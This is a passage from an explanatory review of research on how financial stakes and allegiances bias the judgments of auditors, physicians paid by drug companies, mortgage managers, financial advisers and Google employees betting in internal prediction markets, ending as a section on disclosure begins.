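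Under the normal system, auditors overstated the share of readings within the legal limits by 29 percentage points. Under the new one, they overstated it by about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at the reformed plants, even though the engineers' measurements showed that those plants were not dirtier. The same firms could evidently report more accurately when the incentives changed. The factories also responded by cutting their emissions.

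Duflo and colleagues can't say which reform produced the effect, because they introduced the reforms as a package. Some might have achieved little alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without measuring anything, and occasional checks might not outweigh the business that a reputation for leniency brings in. The accuracy payments probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped just when the payments began. But the researchers introduced the payments at all these plants at once, so this comparison is not randomised.

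The results show that better incentives can make auditors' reports more honest, but not that incentives can correct a sincere bias. In Engelmann and colleagues' perception experiments, larger payments for accuracy reduced bias only when people could use the extra effort to get better evidence. A pollution auditor can get better evidence by taking the sample, but a psychologist rating an offender's personality or an accountant valuing a football team can't take a measurement that would settle the question.

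### What helps auditors resist a client

Some accounting researchers reject the claim that impartial auditing is impossible, because auditors who approve false accounts risk lawsuits and the loss of their reputation. Moore and colleagues concede that none of their participants faced any punishment for fraud, but they doubt that such threats exactly offset the pressure from clients. Field evidence is mixed on whether high consulting fees are linked to biased audits.

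Other auditors may also help protect an auditor from bias. In King's (2002) *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, some participants played managers and others played auditors. The managers sent messages that the auditors had no good reason to believe, and the auditors came to trust them too much. This bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on members to follow group norms. King argues that the result calls the 1997 claim into question because real auditors have colleagues and professional bodies.

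Groups can help only if their norms favour accuracy and they have some power. Arthur Andersen had an internal Professional Standards Group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron. Moore and colleagues (2006) call for legal protection for such groups. They also draw on research that suggests people think more self-critically when they must justify themselves to someone they respect whose opinion they can't guess, but auditors can usually guess their client's opinion.

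Auditors' self-image as professionals may set another limit. Koch and Salterio found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's accounts when they felt more affinity for the client or when it pressured them openly. But auditors who felt that the pressure was too intense and threatened their independence proposed larger corrections, according to Queen's University's Smith School of Business. If this is typical, a friendly client may endanger an auditor's judgment more than a bullying one. However, Koch and Salterio measured proposed corrections, so the auditors who proposed larger ones may have seen the accounts differently or may only have become less willing to oblige the client.

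### Pay or allegiance

The table compares the experiments that assigned professionals or volunteers to a side. The values of d for the auditors and agents are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Judgment | Judge's pay | Expected audience | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' approval of accounts | Did not depend on the answer | Researchers | 0.37 |
| Agents' valuations, second experiment | Flat fee, share of the gain or future business | Researchers | 1.2 |
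| Agents' valuations, third experiment | Flat fee | Researchers | 1.0 |
| Forensic experts' PCL-R scores | Flat fee and a hint of more work | Client's lawyer | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| Forensic experts' Static-99R scores | Flat fee and a hint of more work | Client's lawyer | 0.14 to 0.42 |

The flat-fee agents, like Engel and Glöckner's students, favoured their own side even though they earned more by being accurate. The evidence for a sincere allegiance effect is weaker for working professionals, because the auditors may have applied different standards for different clients and the forensic experts may have wanted more work.

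The effect of money on top of allegiance is much less certain. In the third experiment, buyers and sellers, who profited from the price, were $7.4 million apart in their private valuations, if the text of the paper is right. Their flat-fee agents were $5.2 million apart. The difference could easily be due to chance. It could also have arisen because buyers and sellers did the bargaining themselves. Moore and colleagues split 56 agents between three pay arrangements, but testing whether performance pay widens the agents' gap by 50% would take more than 300 agents split between two.

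Moore and colleagues suggest that money may do less to change beliefs than loyalty does. People who argue a client's case for a bonus can tell themselves that they did it for the money, but those who argue it out of loyalty can't, and may resolve their discomfort by deciding that the client was right. This explanation fits the idea that people adjust their beliefs to protect their self-image, but no experiment here tested it directly.

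In practice, money and allegiance usually come together, because experts work for the side that pays them. The Gujarat reform weakened both at once, since factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. None of these studies tested auditors who are paid centrally but work with the same managers year after year, an arrangement that would remove most of the financial stake but keep the relationship.

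## Physicians who take payments from drug companies

A lunch from a drug company is not strictly a financial stake, because the benefit doesn't depend on what the physician prescribes afterwards, although a physician who hopes for more invitations or a paid speaking job may have one. The physician still has a conflict of interest, because they have a duty to choose the best drug for the patient but accept favours from a company that sells one of the options.

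The United States has unusually detailed data on these favours. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 health reform law, makes drug and device companies report nearly everything of value they give physicians. Companies began tracking the payments in August 2013, and the government publishes them in the Open Payments database with the physician's name, the amount and usually the drug discussed. Researchers match the names to prescriptions under Medicare Part D, the federal drug insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. The database leaves out free samples and sales visits at which the physician accepted nothing.

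Most payments are small. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) reports that more than 95% of payments from 2013 to 2015 were for food, worth $16 on average. The rest averaged $1,239 and made up most of the money. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* reports that 73.7% of physicians who prescribe under Part D received at least one payment, and that those who did received an average of $2,697 a year. Healthcare Brew reported that companies paid healthcare providers $14.7 billion in 2025, including research funding.

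### Comparing paid and unpaid physicians

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covers 279,669 physicians and four brand-name drugs, each of which competed with similar drugs in its class. Compared with physicians who had received no meals promoting a drug, those who had received a single meal had 1.18 times the odds of prescribing it for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 and 1.70 times for two blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

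The last figure is a large relative increase from a small base. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so raising the odds by that much from the average would bring its share to about 1.3%. Rosuvastatin's own increase in odds would raise its share from 8.8% to about 10%.

The study counted prescriptions from all of 2013 but meals only from August to December, so many of the prescriptions came before the recorded meal and can't have resulted from it. Drug companies also monitor what physicians prescribe and send sales representatives to the most promising physicians, so a physician who already liked rosuvastatin was probably more likely to get a meal. DeJong and colleagues describe their finding as an association rather than cause and effect.

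Many other researchers have found the same association. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies in *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?*. HealthDay (2020) reported that 30 of the studies found a positive link in every analysis and the other six had a mix of positive and null results.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. As Carey, Daly and Li (2024) point out in *Nothing for Something*, more than half of the 36 studies did not account for the fact that companies target physicians who prescribe a lot, so those studies could all share the same error. Such studies also tend to use the same data. The ten studies of pain treatment in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* drew on national records from overlapping years, and many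 of the same prescribers appear in several of them.

Mitchell's team also found that physicians who received more money from a company tended to prescribe more of its drug. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) describes this as a sign that the payments caused the increase. In newer research on neurologists who treat multiple sclerosis, the link grew stronger as payments rose from $50 to $5,000, according to HMP Global Learning Network. *Pharma Payments Might Influence MS Drug Prescriptions, Researchers Argue* reports that neurologists were 34% more likely to prescribe a company's drugs if it had paid them that same year, but only 3% more likely if it had paid them four years earlier.

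But a company that spends the most on its best prospects would produce the same pattern even if the money changed nothing. Physicians with more multiple sclerosis patients attend more of the events where they meet companies, a related problem that the neurology researchers acknowledge.

### Before and after the first payment

Carey, Lieber and Miller dealt with targeting by comparing each physician with themselves. They measured how much of a drug a physician prescribed in the months before and after the first recorded payment for it, and subtracted the change over the same months among physicians who were not paid for that drug:

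effect = (paid after − paid before) − (unpaid after − unpaid before)

Suppose a physician has 20 patients on a drug before a company's first lunch and 22 afterwards, while the typical unpaid physician goes from 10 to 11. Comparing only the later figures would attribute 11 patients to the lunch, while comparing the changes attributes one. The second method removes the effect of a lasting preference for the drug, because that preference raises both the "before" and "after" figures. It still assumes that, without the lunch, the paid physician's prescribing would have changed by as much as unpaid physicians' did.

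The main analysis covered 492,767 physicians and 574 drugs. Before their first payment, physicians already generated 9% more spending on the drug than those who were never paid, which confirms that companies target heavier prescribers, but prescribing was changing at the same rate in both groups. Paid physicians' prescribing rose in the month of the payment and stayed higher for most of a year before returning to its old level. Over that year, spending on the drug was 7.6% higher and the number of patients taking it was 1.8% higher. These figures include the effect of later visits, since physicians who received one payment averaged 2.8 payments within twelve months.

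These changes are small but worth a lot to the company. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate, very roughly, that a year of visits to one physician cost $596 and brought in $3,051 in extra sales.

Carey, Daly and Li applied the same method to cancer drugs that physicians administer themselves. In records of more than 20,000 physicians from 2014 to 2018, spending on a drug rose by 4% in the year after a physician first received a company payment related to it. Medicare paid these physicians 104.3% of a drug's average sales price, so they earned more by choosing expensive drugs, which is a financial stake in the strict sense. Yet company payments had about the same effect on them as on the Part D physicians, who had no such stake.

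The before-and-after design rules out the simplest targeting explanation, that companies visit physicians who have always favoured their drug. It is less able to rule out that a representative visited just as a physician was becoming interested in the drug, or that the physician asked for the visit. The flat trends before payment make this unlikely as a general explanation, but they can't exclude a change of mind in the same month as the payment.

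### Near hospitals that restrict gifts

Drug companies choose which physicians to visit, so *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses hospital rules to separate the effect of meals from that choice. Some teaching hospitals limit what their physicians may accept from companies. Sales representatives cover a whole area, so when a large hospital restricts them, they have less reason to visit the area, and independent physicians nearby also get fewer meals. Those physicians didn't write the rules and aren't bound by them. If they also prescribe less of the promoted drugs than similar physicians near lenient hospitals, the missing meals are a plausible reason.

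The effect of a meal is then the difference in average prescribing divided by the difference in the share of physicians who receive meals. For example, if the share who got a meal were 10 percentage points lower near strict hospitals, and average prescribing there were 3 units lower, the estimated effect of a meal would be 30 units per physician.

Grennan and colleagues studied cardiologists who prescribed two branded statins, Lipitor and Crestor, in 2011 and 2012. Receiving meals from a drug's maker raised the average cardiologist's prescribing of that drug by 34%, about as much as cutting the patient's own cost by $28. The effect varied widely, from indistinguishable from zero for cardiologists at the 10th percentile to nearly twice the average for those at the 90th. Companies directed their meals at the cardiologists likely to respond most, including many who would otherwise have prescribed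 less of the company's drug than average. Comparing paid with unpaid physicians could therefore understate or exaggerate the effect of meals.

| Study | Physicians | Comparison | Effect on the promoted drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeJong and colleagues | 279,669, four drugs | Physicians with no recorded meal | Odds 1.18 to 2.18 times as high |
| Carey, Lieber and Miller | 492,767, 574 drugs | Same physician earlier, and unpaid physicians | Spending up 7.6% over a year |
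| Carey, Daly and Li | From a sample of over 20,000, cancer drugs | Same physician earlier, and unpaid physicians | Spending up 4% over a year |
| Grennan and colleagues | Cardiologists, two statins | Similar physicians near hospitals with looser rules | Prescribing up 34% |

The 34% estimate is far above the other two causal estimates, partly because it measures a different effect. Grennan and colleagues estimated the effect of an ongoing relationship with a company compared with none. The before-and-after studies measured what changed when payments started after at least a year without any, so they excluded the physicians whom companies visit most.

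The method also assumes that strict hospitals affect their neighbours only through company visits. If sceptical attitudes towards marketing also spread from those hospitals, the estimate is too high. Grennan and colleagues found it particularly important to compare physicians in similar markets, and an earlier version of their paper put the effect at about 70%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

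### Information, reminders and favours

Targeting can't explain all of this, so something about the visits, though not necessarily the gift, changes what physicians prescribe. Representatives bring trial results and dosing advice, and a physician who learns that a drug is better than they thought should prescribe more of it. Even a physician who learns nothing may think of the drug sooner. Physicians may also feel, knowingly or not, that they owe the company something.

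Carey, Lieber and Miller found almost the same rise in spending when they looked only at payments of $20 or less. The gift evidently doesn't have to be large, but that fits all three explanations, since even a small gift can make people feel obliged. The effect faded within a year, which fits a reminder or short-lived goodwill better than a lasting change of opinion, although physicians can also forget what they have learned.

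In *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, Agha and Zeltzer (2022) studied prescriptions for anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. After a physician received a payment, prescriptions rose both for patients whom guidelines recommend treating and for patients with a medical reason not to take the drug. Accurate information should have increased prescriptions only for the first group.

They also found that the paid physicians' peers prescribed more of the drug, accounting for a quarter of the 23% rise in prescriptions that payments caused over three years. The peers hadn't received the payments themselves, so a wish to return the favour can't easily explain their behaviour. More likely, the paid physicians passed on a favourable view of the drug, or their peers copied them.

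Huang, Li and Basu (2025), in *The Role of Physician Altruism in the Physician-Industry Relationship*, used an online experiment to measure how selfish physicians were. The physicians divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 25 times, at varying exchange rates, and received the outcome of one round for real. Of the 267 whom the researchers could match to prescription records, 48 clearly put more weight on the stranger's money than on their own. After adjustment for age, specialty and similar traits, the other 219 received an average of $1,775 a year more from drug companies than those 48.

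Among physicians who at some point received a payment for a drug, the less altruistic ones had about 2.5 more claims for it a year after the first payment, while the altruistic ones had about 2.8 fewer. If visits worked only by conveying information, both groups should have responded much the same. Their responses were similar for cardiovascular drugs, some of which have clear benefits and few substitutes. They differed most for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, where several products have nearly the same effect and returning a favour does the patient little harm.

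The evidence for a fall in prescribing among altruistic physicians is weak. Only about 33 of the 48 (69%) ever received a payment, and the researchers had not specified this analysis in advance. In the full sample, the altruistic physicians' prescribing was already rising before they were paid, which suggests that companies sometimes time their payments to follow such rises. When Huang and colleagues allowed for these trends, the fall was no longer significant, but the rise among the less altruistic physicians remained.

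None of these studies separates the effect of the meal from that of the sales pitch, because the two almost always come together. A company could separate them by sending the same representative with the same slides to every physician and choosing at random who gets lunch.

### Whether patients are worse off

Defenders argue that the visits bring busy physicians up to date. A change in prescribing harms nobody if the new drug is at least as good, and it helps patients if physicians were prescribing too little. Statins provide the best support for this view. Grennan and colleagues note that full adoption of the 2013 cardiology guidelines would have increased statin use by 24%.

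Grennan and colleagues found that whether the meals helped or hurt consumers depends on how well physicians were prescribing without them. If physicians' choices already served patients' interests, the meals hurt consumers, largely by moving them from generic statins to branded ones that cost about seven times as much. If physicians were prescribing far too few statins, the meals did consumers more good than harm. Using clinical evidence on how much longer statins help people live, the researchers conclude that physicians were prescribing far too few. This conclusion applies to an effective and underused type of drug, and they expect the balance of good and harm to vary widely elsewhere.

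Carey, Lieber and Miller looked for harm from the payments in two ways and found none. Five major drugs lost their patents during the study, which allowed physicians to switch patients to cheaper versions of the same molecule. Physicians paid by the brand-name company switched patients just as quickly as other physicians. The researchers also ranked the drugs in three classes by their average effect in clinical trials, and found that payments did not lead physicians to prescribe weaker ones. They could rule out a drop in average effectiveness of more than 0.007 standard deviations.

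Both tests can miss harm. Pharmacists often replace a brand with its generic version, so the prompt switch may be partly due to them. And a drug that works well on average can still be wrong for a particular patient, as Agha and Zeltzer found with anticoagulants. An older review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, covered research up to July 2016. In 15 of its 19 studies, contact with companies was associated with more inappropriate prescribing, lower prescribing quality or higher costs, but none of the 19 measured patients' health outcomes.

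Carey, Daly and Li found that after a physician's first payment for any cancer drug, the number of patients they treated with cancer drugs rose by 6.3% and their total spending on these drugs rose by 8.9%. The researchers detected no fall in patients' chances of dying within a year. Their data rule out a fall of more than 0.74 percentage points, but they calculate from clinical trials that new drugs of this kind should have produced a fall of about 2 points.

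That benchmark is too demanding because it assumes that every patient of a paid physician moved to a better treatment, whereas the payments changed treatment for only a small share of them. If the risk of death fell by 2 points for 6% to 9% of patients, average mortality would fall by less than 0.2 points, too little for the study to have detected. The extra treatment may therefore have worked as well as it did in trials. The finding on cost is more robust. Even at the optimistic end of the estimates that adjust for how ill patients were, each additional year of healthy life cost about $140,000, above the $100,000 that the researchers give as the usual US limit.

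### What physicians believe about the drugs and themselves

Prescriptions alone don't show what a physician believes. A physician who thinks two statins are equally good can prescribe the one a friendly representative sells without believing anything false about either. Researchers have seldom asked physicians what they think of the drugs, and only one of the 19 studies in the older review measured physicians' beliefs.

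Payments seem to have made no difference when physicians could switch patients from a brand to its generic. The two contain the same molecule, so there is no medical argument for keeping most patients on the expensive one. Similarly, in the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, learning about a commission early made no difference when one investment was plainly better. Physicians who knowingly put the company first would be expected to resist generics, so their prompt switching counts against outright corruption. It fits a bias that operates only when the right choice is open to interpretation, but it also fits physicians who return favours only when patients lose nothing by it.

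Physicians are wary of companies' motives. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research which found that they rate a drug trial as less rigorous when they learn that industry paid for it, whatever its actual quality. Evidently, a physician can distrust a company's evidence and still respond to its visits.

Many also think that the visits affect other physicians. For *Of principles and pens*, Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) surveyed 117 first- and second-year residents (physicians in training) in one university's internal medicine programme, and 105 replied. Public Citizen reports that only 39% said promotions influenced their own prescribing, but 84% thought promotions influenced other physicians. At least 45% must therefore have thought that promotions influenced others but not themselves.

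The two percentages are less contradictory than they seem. If 39% of residents really were influenced, a resident who claimed to be immune but said that promotions affect other physicians could have been right about both. Grennan and colleagues found some cardiologists on whom meals had no detectable effect. But people are poor judges of whether they belong to that group. In Moore and colleagues' study, agents who valued a company knew that their role had swayed them but underestimated by how much. Because their answers were confidential, the residents had less reason to deny an influence they had noticed, so many of their denials were probably sincere.

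Physicians may also need a reason to feel that accepting gifts is fair. Sah and Loewenstein tested this in 2009 in *Because I'm Worth It*, with 301 residents in paediatrics and family medicine who thought they were taking a survey about quality of life and values. One randomly chosen group of 120 answered questions about the sacrifices they had made for their medical education before rating how acceptable they found various gifts from drug companies. A second group of 121 answered the same questions and was then also asked whether such sacrifices might justify accepting gifts. The remaining 60 judged the gifts without either prompt.

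Reminding residents of their sacrifices made gifts seem more acceptable to them. The Incidental Economist's *Conflicts of interest in medicine*, citing the published abstract, reports that suggesting the justification raised acceptance further, to 60.3%, with odds 1.45 times those in the group that received only the reminders. But most of the residents who read the justification said they disagreed with it.

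Reminding the residents of their years of hard training gave them no new evidence about whether a free dinner distorts prescribing. The reminders may have made gifts feel deserved, which would change what residents thought was fair rather than what they believed about the facts. The study measured attitudes to gifts, not prescribing, and nobody received anything for their answers. It shows that an excuse can easily influence people who reject it when asked, which is one way for physicians to accept a company's hospitality and still see themselves as independent.

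## Finance and technology employees who invest their own money

Unlike physicians, who prescribe drugs for other people, many people in finance can buy what they sell, so their own purchases help show what they believe. For example, a banker who packages home loans but secretly expects house prices to crash would be unlikely to buy a second house.

Insiders sometimes choose differently for themselves. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) cites Levitt and Syverson, who found that estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. Other researchers found that pharmacists and chefs tend to buy cheaper store brands instead of national brands.

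When insiders buy what they sell, their pay is only one possible source of their confidence in it. A mortgage trader's bonus might have made the trader too optimistic about housing, or optimists might be more likely to go into mortgages. The trader may also have been trained to use a pricing model that assumed house prices never fall everywhere at once, or may have read the same reports as colleagues and talked to them all day. Training and shared information could persuade even someone without a financial stake.

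### Mortgage managers and their own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether people in the mortgage business expected the 2008 crisis. Banks had been bundling home loans into securities and selling them to investors, which contributed to a housing boom. Average home prices across 20 US metropolitan areas doubled from 2000 to 2006 and then fell by more than 30%.

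The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice-presidents, from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the homes they had bought and sold. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts, who worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom but didn't cover housebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law.

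Managers who expected a crash could have sold homes before it came, or at least avoided buying more if they couldn't predict its timing. But from 2004 to 2006, managers were on average no more likely to sell than the other groups, and they bought more. The table shows how many second homes and more expensive replacement homes each group bought per 100 homeowners. It leaves out first homes because people often buy those when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they think of the market.

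| Year | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Only the 2005 gap between managers and analysts is clearly too large to be due to chance. Compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, the managers' buying and selling had cost them 2.7 percentage points more by the end of 2010 than the analysts' had.

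The managers may have bought more homes simply because they had more money. Their average income, as stated on mortgage applications, was 37% higher in the boom than in the years before it, while analysts' was 16% higher. But anyone who expected the mortgage market to collapse should also have expected to lose their bonus and perhaps their job, and so should have bought a home that was modest for their income. The managers paid an average of 3.4 times their income during the boom, up slightly from 3.2 times before it. In 2007 and 2008 they sold many of these homes, and the sales were concentrated among those who had lost their jobs.

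Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. A person's own home is also weak evidence of what they thought of loans to poorer borrowers. Lawsuits after the crash uncovered emails in which people who created mortgage securities called the securities garbage. A trader could sincerely expect house prices to keep rising and still know that a particular bundle of loans was bad.

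The managers' optimism about house prices seems to have been sincere, but its cause is less clear. The 161 managers who worked for firms that issued mortgage securities did 6 percentage points worse with their homes than the 239 who worked for investors. Issuers had more reason to think well of mortgages, since they profited when others bought, so the gap is consistent with a bias caused by the stake. But they had also chosen to work on the selling side and worked among other sellers, which could also explain the gap.

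The comparison with stock analysts helps rule out the possibility that finance simply attracted optimists, since the analysts would then have bought as many homes as the managers did. It doesn't rule out the possibility that mortgage work attracted people who were optimistic about housing in particular. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), in an early draft with the same title, found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. Knowing the property market well therefore did not necessarily make people too optimistic, although lawyers and traders learn different things about it.

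The managers may also have been wrong without being biased. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all available information rationally might have missed the bubble. That could explain why the managers didn't sell, but not why they bought more than the analysts.

### Advisers who held the funds they sold

Linnainmaa and colleagues compared how 3,276 Canadian financial advisers and about 488,000 clients invested between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, and Canadian law did not require them to put their clients' interests first. The researchers could observe the advisers before, during and after the time they had this stake.

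The funds in the advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid. Both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have in comparable passive investments, which track the market. Advisers also traded often and bought funds that had recently done well. Those who did this more tended to have clients who did too, though the correlations were modest, at 0.14 to 0.29.

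Several findings count against the idea that advisers buy expensive funds only so they can tell clients they own them too. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it. Advisers invested most like their clients when their own portfolios were large, which is when pretending would have cost them most. Advisers who left the industry mostly kept investing the same way, a result that also appears in the published version of the study (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021).

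Advisers' behaviour after leaving the industry could still be an effect of the commissions, since the bias of Chen and Gesche's laboratory advisers also partly persisted after their bonus ended. Portfolios from before advisers joined the industry are therefore better evidence about the cause. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers' trading did not change systematically from before they entered the industry to after they left it. If commissions or training had created the advisers' belief in expensive funds, that belief should have grown when they joined.

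This suggests selection, or beliefs that many ordinary investors share, since people who invest without an adviser make similar mistakes. However, the data came from the two firms where the advisers worked, so anyone whose portfolio appears there before they became an adviser was probably already a client and may have been following another adviser's recommendations.

Pay can affect the advice clients receive without changing any adviser's mind, because it can affect who becomes an adviser. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that a firm with poor incentives could hire people who will sincerely give expensive advice. They doubt that this happened at the two firms they studied, where advisers were more like franchisees than employees and needed little more than a licence to join. But selection may still have occurred after they joined, since advisers had to attract enough clients to stay in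 business, and genuine enthusiasm for a fund may help to sell it.

The study doesn't show that every adviser was sincere. About a quarter of the advisers at the two firms had no portfolio there. Most of them were probably beginners, but an adviser who distrusted the funds would have had good reason to invest elsewhere. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft of the study, also reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests.

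### Savings in the employer's shares or funds

Researchers could learn what employees think of their own company by looking at whether they buy its shares. Employees already depend on the company for their salary, so those who also put their retirement savings into it could lose both at once. Someone who takes that risk voluntarily is probably confident in the company.

Employees who buy their own company's shares may also do so out of loyalty, so Cheng and colleagues studied home purchases instead, citing Cohen's *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice* (2009). The same problem affects research by Dvorak and Norbu (2013), which Linnainmaa and colleagues describe. Employees of fund companies put a disproportionate share of their 401(k) accounts, a common type of US workplace pension, into their own firm's expensive, actively managed funds. They may have joined the firm because they already believed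 in active management, learned to believe in it there, or picked the funds they knew best. A small personal investment would do little for the firm's profits, so these employees probably didn't choose the funds to protect their jobs.

Share purchases are also harder to interpret than purchases of homes or funds because they give the employee a stake in the company. An employee who buys shares out of optimism then has a financial reason to stay optimistic, so a link between shareholdings and optimism can't show which came first.

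Shares that employees receive as pay are even weaker evidence of what they believe. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention* that about 28% of US private-sector workers receive some of their pay in equity. Employees can't sell shares that haven't vested, however pessimistic they are about the company.

### Betting on the company's own goals

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets where employees of Google, Ford and an unnamed basic-materials company bet on future events. Google's markets ran from April 2005 to September 2007 and were open to all employees. Many questions were about the company's quarterly goals, such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a project would finish on time.

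Google employees traded contracts that paid one unit of play money if a particular outcome occurred. If a contract on a project finishing on time trades at 0.46, the price implies a 46% chance that it will. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% can expect to profit by selling. At the end of each quarter, Google converted employees' play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader.

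Google's internal prediction markets provide the closest evidence on how employees who hold equity judge their own company. Google paid its staff partly in shares and options, so they had a financial stake in its success. In the markets, they earned more by being accurate, and the outcomes later became known. Home purchases and fund holdings show whether people believed in what they sold, but the prediction markets also show how wrong employees were about their company.

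Google employees who traded in the company's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about Google. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) looked at questions with two possible outcomes, one of them better for Google. The better outcome traded at an average price implying a 46% chance, but buyers lost an average of 26 points, so it happened only about 20% of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

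In an earlier version of their article, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) estimated how far the price of the best outcome for Google was above its true value on different topics.

| Topic | Markets | Overpricing of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 points |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points (not significant) |
| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 points (not significant) |
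| Outside events | 42 | −11 points |

If the financial stake were the main cause, employees should have been at least as biased about demand as about project delays, because demand affects a company's share price at least as much as a typical delay does. The pattern looks more like overconfidence in their own and their colleagues' work. But Google ran no markets on the questions that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, so there is no evidence on whether employees were biased about the questions where their stake was largest.

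Some employees may have placed bets that didn't reflect their beliefs. Google displayed the prices on the home page of its internal website, so a team could have bid up its own project's apparent chances to impress managers. People working on a project and their friends did tend to bet optimistically on it, although the tendency was statistically significant only for the friends.

### Share prices, new staff and neighbours

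Optimism rose and fell with Google's share price, which bluffing can't easily explain. After the shares rose 2% in a day, a fairly ordinary movement, prices for outcomes good for Google were 3 to 4 points higher than usual. The effect disappeared within about a day. Real good news about the company should have had a more lasting effect, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the pattern to mood.

In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared Google employees with larger and smaller grants of shares and options. When Google's share price rose, employees were happier with the company and more optimistic about it, but they also judged job applicants and new ideas more harshly. Mood and many kinds of behaviour changed more among those with larger grants. These employees were no more sensitive than others to the stock market as a whole, which suggests that their financial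 stake in Google mattered.

This is the most direct evidence that equity affects how employees see their company, but Google didn't assign the grants at random. Employees who received more equity may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about the company's success. The study measured responses to daily price changes, so it would not detect a steady bias from owning shares for years.

New employees were more optimistic than those who had been at Google longer. They had probably built up less valuable stakes than colleagues who joined before the shares rose, so the size of their stakes doesn't easily explain their optimism. Selection might explain it, if people join a company because they expect it to do well. Inexperience might also explain it, since most new staff came straight from university. Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet only about 65% of the time,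 and newcomers may have mistaken these goals for forecasts until training on the job reduced their bias.

The market as a whole also became more accurate. The best outcome for Google was overpriced by about 21 points at the start of the period, but this bias had disappeared by the end. Traders who had done well tended to bet against optimistic outcomes, and those who had done badly were more likely to stop trading. Some of the improvement therefore came from a change in who was trading, and it is unclear how much individual traders learned. The number of trades a person had made had no significant effect on how optimistic their bets were.

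Shared information clearly influenced the bets too. Employees tended to make the same bets as people who sat within a few feet of them. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. Google's staff moved desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could test whether this was because like-minded people chose to sit together. Employees' bets resembled those of their current neighbours and of people they had sat near three months earlier, but not those of people they would sit near three months later. Opinions, accurate or not, evidently spread between neighbours.

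This makes it harder to measure the effect of a stake. If equity made a few employees too optimistic, their neighbours might pick up the same view, including those with little equity. Comparing employees with large and small grants would then understate the effect. A whole office could also become too optimistic for reasons unrelated to money.

The other two companies provide only limited evidence on optimism. At Ford, employees bet on weekly car sales and on whether focus groups would like new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. Prices for the features were about 11 points too high on average, but the researchers could use only about two weeks of data from these markets. Betting on a good result at Ford also always meant buying a contract, so employees who preferred buying to selling would have produced the same pattern. At the materials company, 57 employees bet mostly on outside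 events such as commodity prices, and they showed no general optimism.

The markets were biased, but they still beat the forecasts of the companies' own experts, although at Ford the improvement could have been due to chance. Employees as a group can therefore know more about their company's prospects than its official forecasts reflect. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior managers asked for a prediction market to be shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project.

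## What happens to advice when a conflict of interest is disclosed

Google's employees knew that their colleagues were also paid partly in shares, but patients, investors and clients often don't know what an adviser stands to gain. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling them about the adviser's conflict of interest. The SEC chose disclosure for auditors' consulting fees in 2000, and the Sunshine Act applies it to physicians. An AI researcher who mentions their shares before defending their employer is also disclosing a conflict.

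Disclosure leaves the financial stake in place. It helps only if recipients work out how much the stake has biased the advice and correct for it by about the right amount, and if disclosing the stake doesn't make the advice itself worse.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure with 147 students, each either an adviser or an estimator, and six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. Fuller results appear in Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title.

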